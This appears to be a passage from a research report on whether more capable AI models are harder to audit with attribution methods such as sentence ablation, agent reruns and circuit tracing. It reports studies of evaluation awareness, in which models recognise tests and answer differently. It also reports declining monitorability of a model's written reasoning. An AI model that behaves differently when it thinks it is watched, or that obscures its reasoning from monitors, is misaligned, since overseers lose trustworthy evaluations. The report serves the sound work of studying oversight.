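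If the employer only wants to know whether the sentence changes the outcome, near-certainty is not a problem, because the sentence hardly changes it. But near-certainty makes it harder to find out why the outcome is so certain, for example whether the applicant's name contributes. To find out, the analyst can remove several sentences at once until the interview rate is well below 100%, and test single sentences from there. As with any random ablation, the results apply to a weaker application than the original.

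Steadier answers can also make an analyst's work easier. In the medical experiment described earlier, paraphrases changed less than half as many answers from the larger model as from the smaller one. To detect an edit that changes five percentage points more answers than the paraphrase does, an analyst would need about 860 answers of each kind from the smaller model and 490 from the larger. The persona experiments gave less clear results, so larger models are not steadier in every test.

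### What a capable model can work out for itself

Deleting a sentence removes its influence only if the model can't recover the information by writing the idea again or by drawing on its training. The more a model knows, the more it can recover. Suppose a prompt says that someone has a nursing degree and a nursing licence, and the analyst deletes only the sentence about the degree. A model that knows nurses need a degree to get a licence can still infer the qualification, which a less informed model would lose. To measure the degree's influence on the better-informed model, the analyst has to remove all the sentences that imply it, and these are harder to find than sentences that repeat it.

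The earlier experiments on deleted ideas and prior knowledge didn't establish how quickly these effects grow with capability.

### The cost of longer runs

Agents that can complete longer tasks also produce longer records. If an analyst reruns an agent K times from each of its T steps, each rerun covers only the remaining steps, so the total number of steps is

K × T(T + 1) / 2

With 100 reruns from each step, this gives:

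| Steps in the original run | Reruns | Steps in all the reruns | Equivalent number of complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 550 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 505,000 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,050,000 | 50,050 |

Analysing a run ten times as long takes nearly a hundred times as many steps. The amount of computation grows even more, because the context gets longer during a run and later steps have more text to process. Finding out which part of the context influenced which later step adds more work. Even if each step added only one part to the context, a run of 1,000 steps would have 499,500 pairs to test, not counting repeated tests.

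An analyst can often search for the step that mattered instead of testing every step. If a single step decides the outcome, the analyst can rerun the agent from the middle, see whether the bad outcome is already likely there, and repeat this on the half in which its probability rises. With 100 reruns per tested step, a run of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds, or 1,000 reruns instead of 100,000. The search doesn't work when the influence builds up gradually, as it did with hints in written reasoning. For long documents, ContextCite's random ablations similarly reduce the number of reruns when few sentences matter.

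Newer models may also be cheaper to run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better in several evaluations while producing substantially fewer tokens, and it estimates that each task cost less than with earlier models, although each token costs more. Lower costs help the employer with the ten-sentence application, which stays the same length whichever model reads it. They help less with agents, because the number of steps in the analysis grows with the square of the run's length. A price ten times lower therefore pays for analysing runs only about three times as long.

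### Models that recognise a test

Ablated prompts can look artificial, and a model may answer differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early findings on the signs of a test, including evaluation vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the exact purpose of tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

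It is less clear whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it follows a power law across four model families, which would let researchers forecast it in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objects that the earlier study typically included only one or two sizes per family. He tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5.

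Manek used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal values, to tell test prompts from real-use ones. He built it from 203 pairs of test and real-use prompts and tried it on 400 others. Its score, known as AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real-use one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen family, the score rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the models whether each prompt was a test, the smallest Gemma was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%.

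These results are good evidence against one smooth law for all model families, but they don't show that awareness stops growing in the most capable models, which are much larger and were trained differently. A probe can also find information that never affects the answers. Manek reports each model's score at its best layer, which raises the scores slightly and makes the 0.59 hard to distinguish from guessing.

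More recent work suggests that the problem already arises in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found scores above 0.7 in all six models it examined. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters mostly rely on a prompt's structure to recognise tests, but those near the top of that range begin to use its content. If that continues, tidying up the format of an altered prompt will help less with more capable models. When the study both edited the prompts and changed the models' internal values, the behaviour changed in about 71% of 200 prompts that models had readily recognised as tests.

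These studies compare tests with real use, so they don't directly show whether a model treats an application with a missing sentence as a test. Deleting one sentence probably does little to reveal the test, since a nine-sentence application looks like any other. Repeating the same prompt hundreds of times doesn't reveal it either, because each run normally starts without any record of the others. Blank markers, applications with half their sentences missing, and the simulated tools that researchers use when they rerun agents are more conspicuous. A control edit that looks as artificial as the edit being studied offers some protection, because any reaction to being tested should then affect both versions.

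### How much the reasoning reveals

An analyst may learn less from reading a newer model's reasoning than from reading an older one's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's monitorability, or how well a reader of its reasoning can tell what it is doing, has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. This changes little for customers who never see the reasoning, but it matters more for investigations like METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, which relied on the agents' written reasoning to establish their motives.

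That comparison covered two models from one company, and a wider comparison found no such trend. Across the 12 open models that Young tested with hints, the number of parameters active for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B, with 5 billion active parameters, had the second-highest rate. Training seems to matter more than size, at least within this group.

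A model's architecture can also make it harder to check. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so lets the model do more work between one written token and the next. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. If the experts are right, part of the difficulty in checking models comes from a choice of architecture, and companies could agree to limit it.

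OpenAI's guide for developers also says that Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context, including instructions in files it reads while working. The guide suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the instruction that made it pause. Models' reports about their own reasons have done poorly in tests, so the answer is best treated as a lead, which the developer can check by deleting the quoted instruction and counting how often the model still pauses.

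### Looking inside the model

Researchers with full access to a model can try to trace a prompt's influence through the model's internal values. Anthropic's circuit tracing, introduced in 2025, draws a graph of the internal features that connect a prompt to an output. A feature is a pattern of values that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Such methods could reveal influence that doesn't appear in the model's written output. But as Chlenski and colleagues point out, most of them require full access to the model, so an employer who uses a hosted model can't apply them.

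As with sentences, attributing an output to features raises the question of whether the scores match the effects of an intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores of 116 features with what happened when the researchers changed those features. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was about 0.26 with a linear probe and 0.28 with a small neural network. The scores hardly predicted the direction of the effect. The linear probe's own weights predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.41. These figures describe how well the scores rank individual features, not the share of the model's behaviour that the features explain.

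Developers could build models that are easier to test, much as Hase and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on shortened texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, scores must predict the effects of a given kind of intervention within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included that kind of intervention. For instance, if the analyst masks sentences, the training must have included masked contexts. Only the developer can train the model this way, but doing so would remove one objection to ablation, however capable the model is.

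### Is there a measured trend?

The most direct comparison of attribution quality with capability covers only three models. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) scored attributions for GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found better attributions for models with higher published accuracy. The correlation was about 0.80, but with three models a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The paper also treats a high score as a sign that the model relies on words relevant to the meaning, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

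*RSAT* (2026) found a clearer improvement with size after training small models to cite their evidence in a fixed format when they answer questions about tables. On a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of the citations rose from 0.48 to 0.97 in the Llama family between about 1 and 8 billion parameters, and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the Qwen family. The largest model was still far smaller than today's leading models. The result shows that more capable models can cite their evidence more faithfully when developers train them to, but it doesn't show how well an outside method would explain a model without such training.

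The stand-in study doesn't show a decline either. Its median r² for removing sentences was 0.399 for pairs of the smaller models that the team ran itself, 0.404 for pairs of one smaller and one hosted model, and 0.521 for pairs of hosted models. The first figure is low partly because the smallest Qwen model, which agreed poorly with all the others, is in four of those ten pairs. Even so, the hosted models were no harder to match than the smaller ones.

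The claim that more capable models are harder to check rests on mechanisms such as longer runs and near-certain answers, but no measured trend in attribution quality yet supports it. Researchers could test for such a trend in a family of open models of many sizes. They would add sentences to the prompts that shift each model's log-odds of an answer by the same amount, apply one attribution method to every model, and compare its success with the best that random variation allows for that model. Because all the models would be fully open, differences in access couldn't explain a decline.
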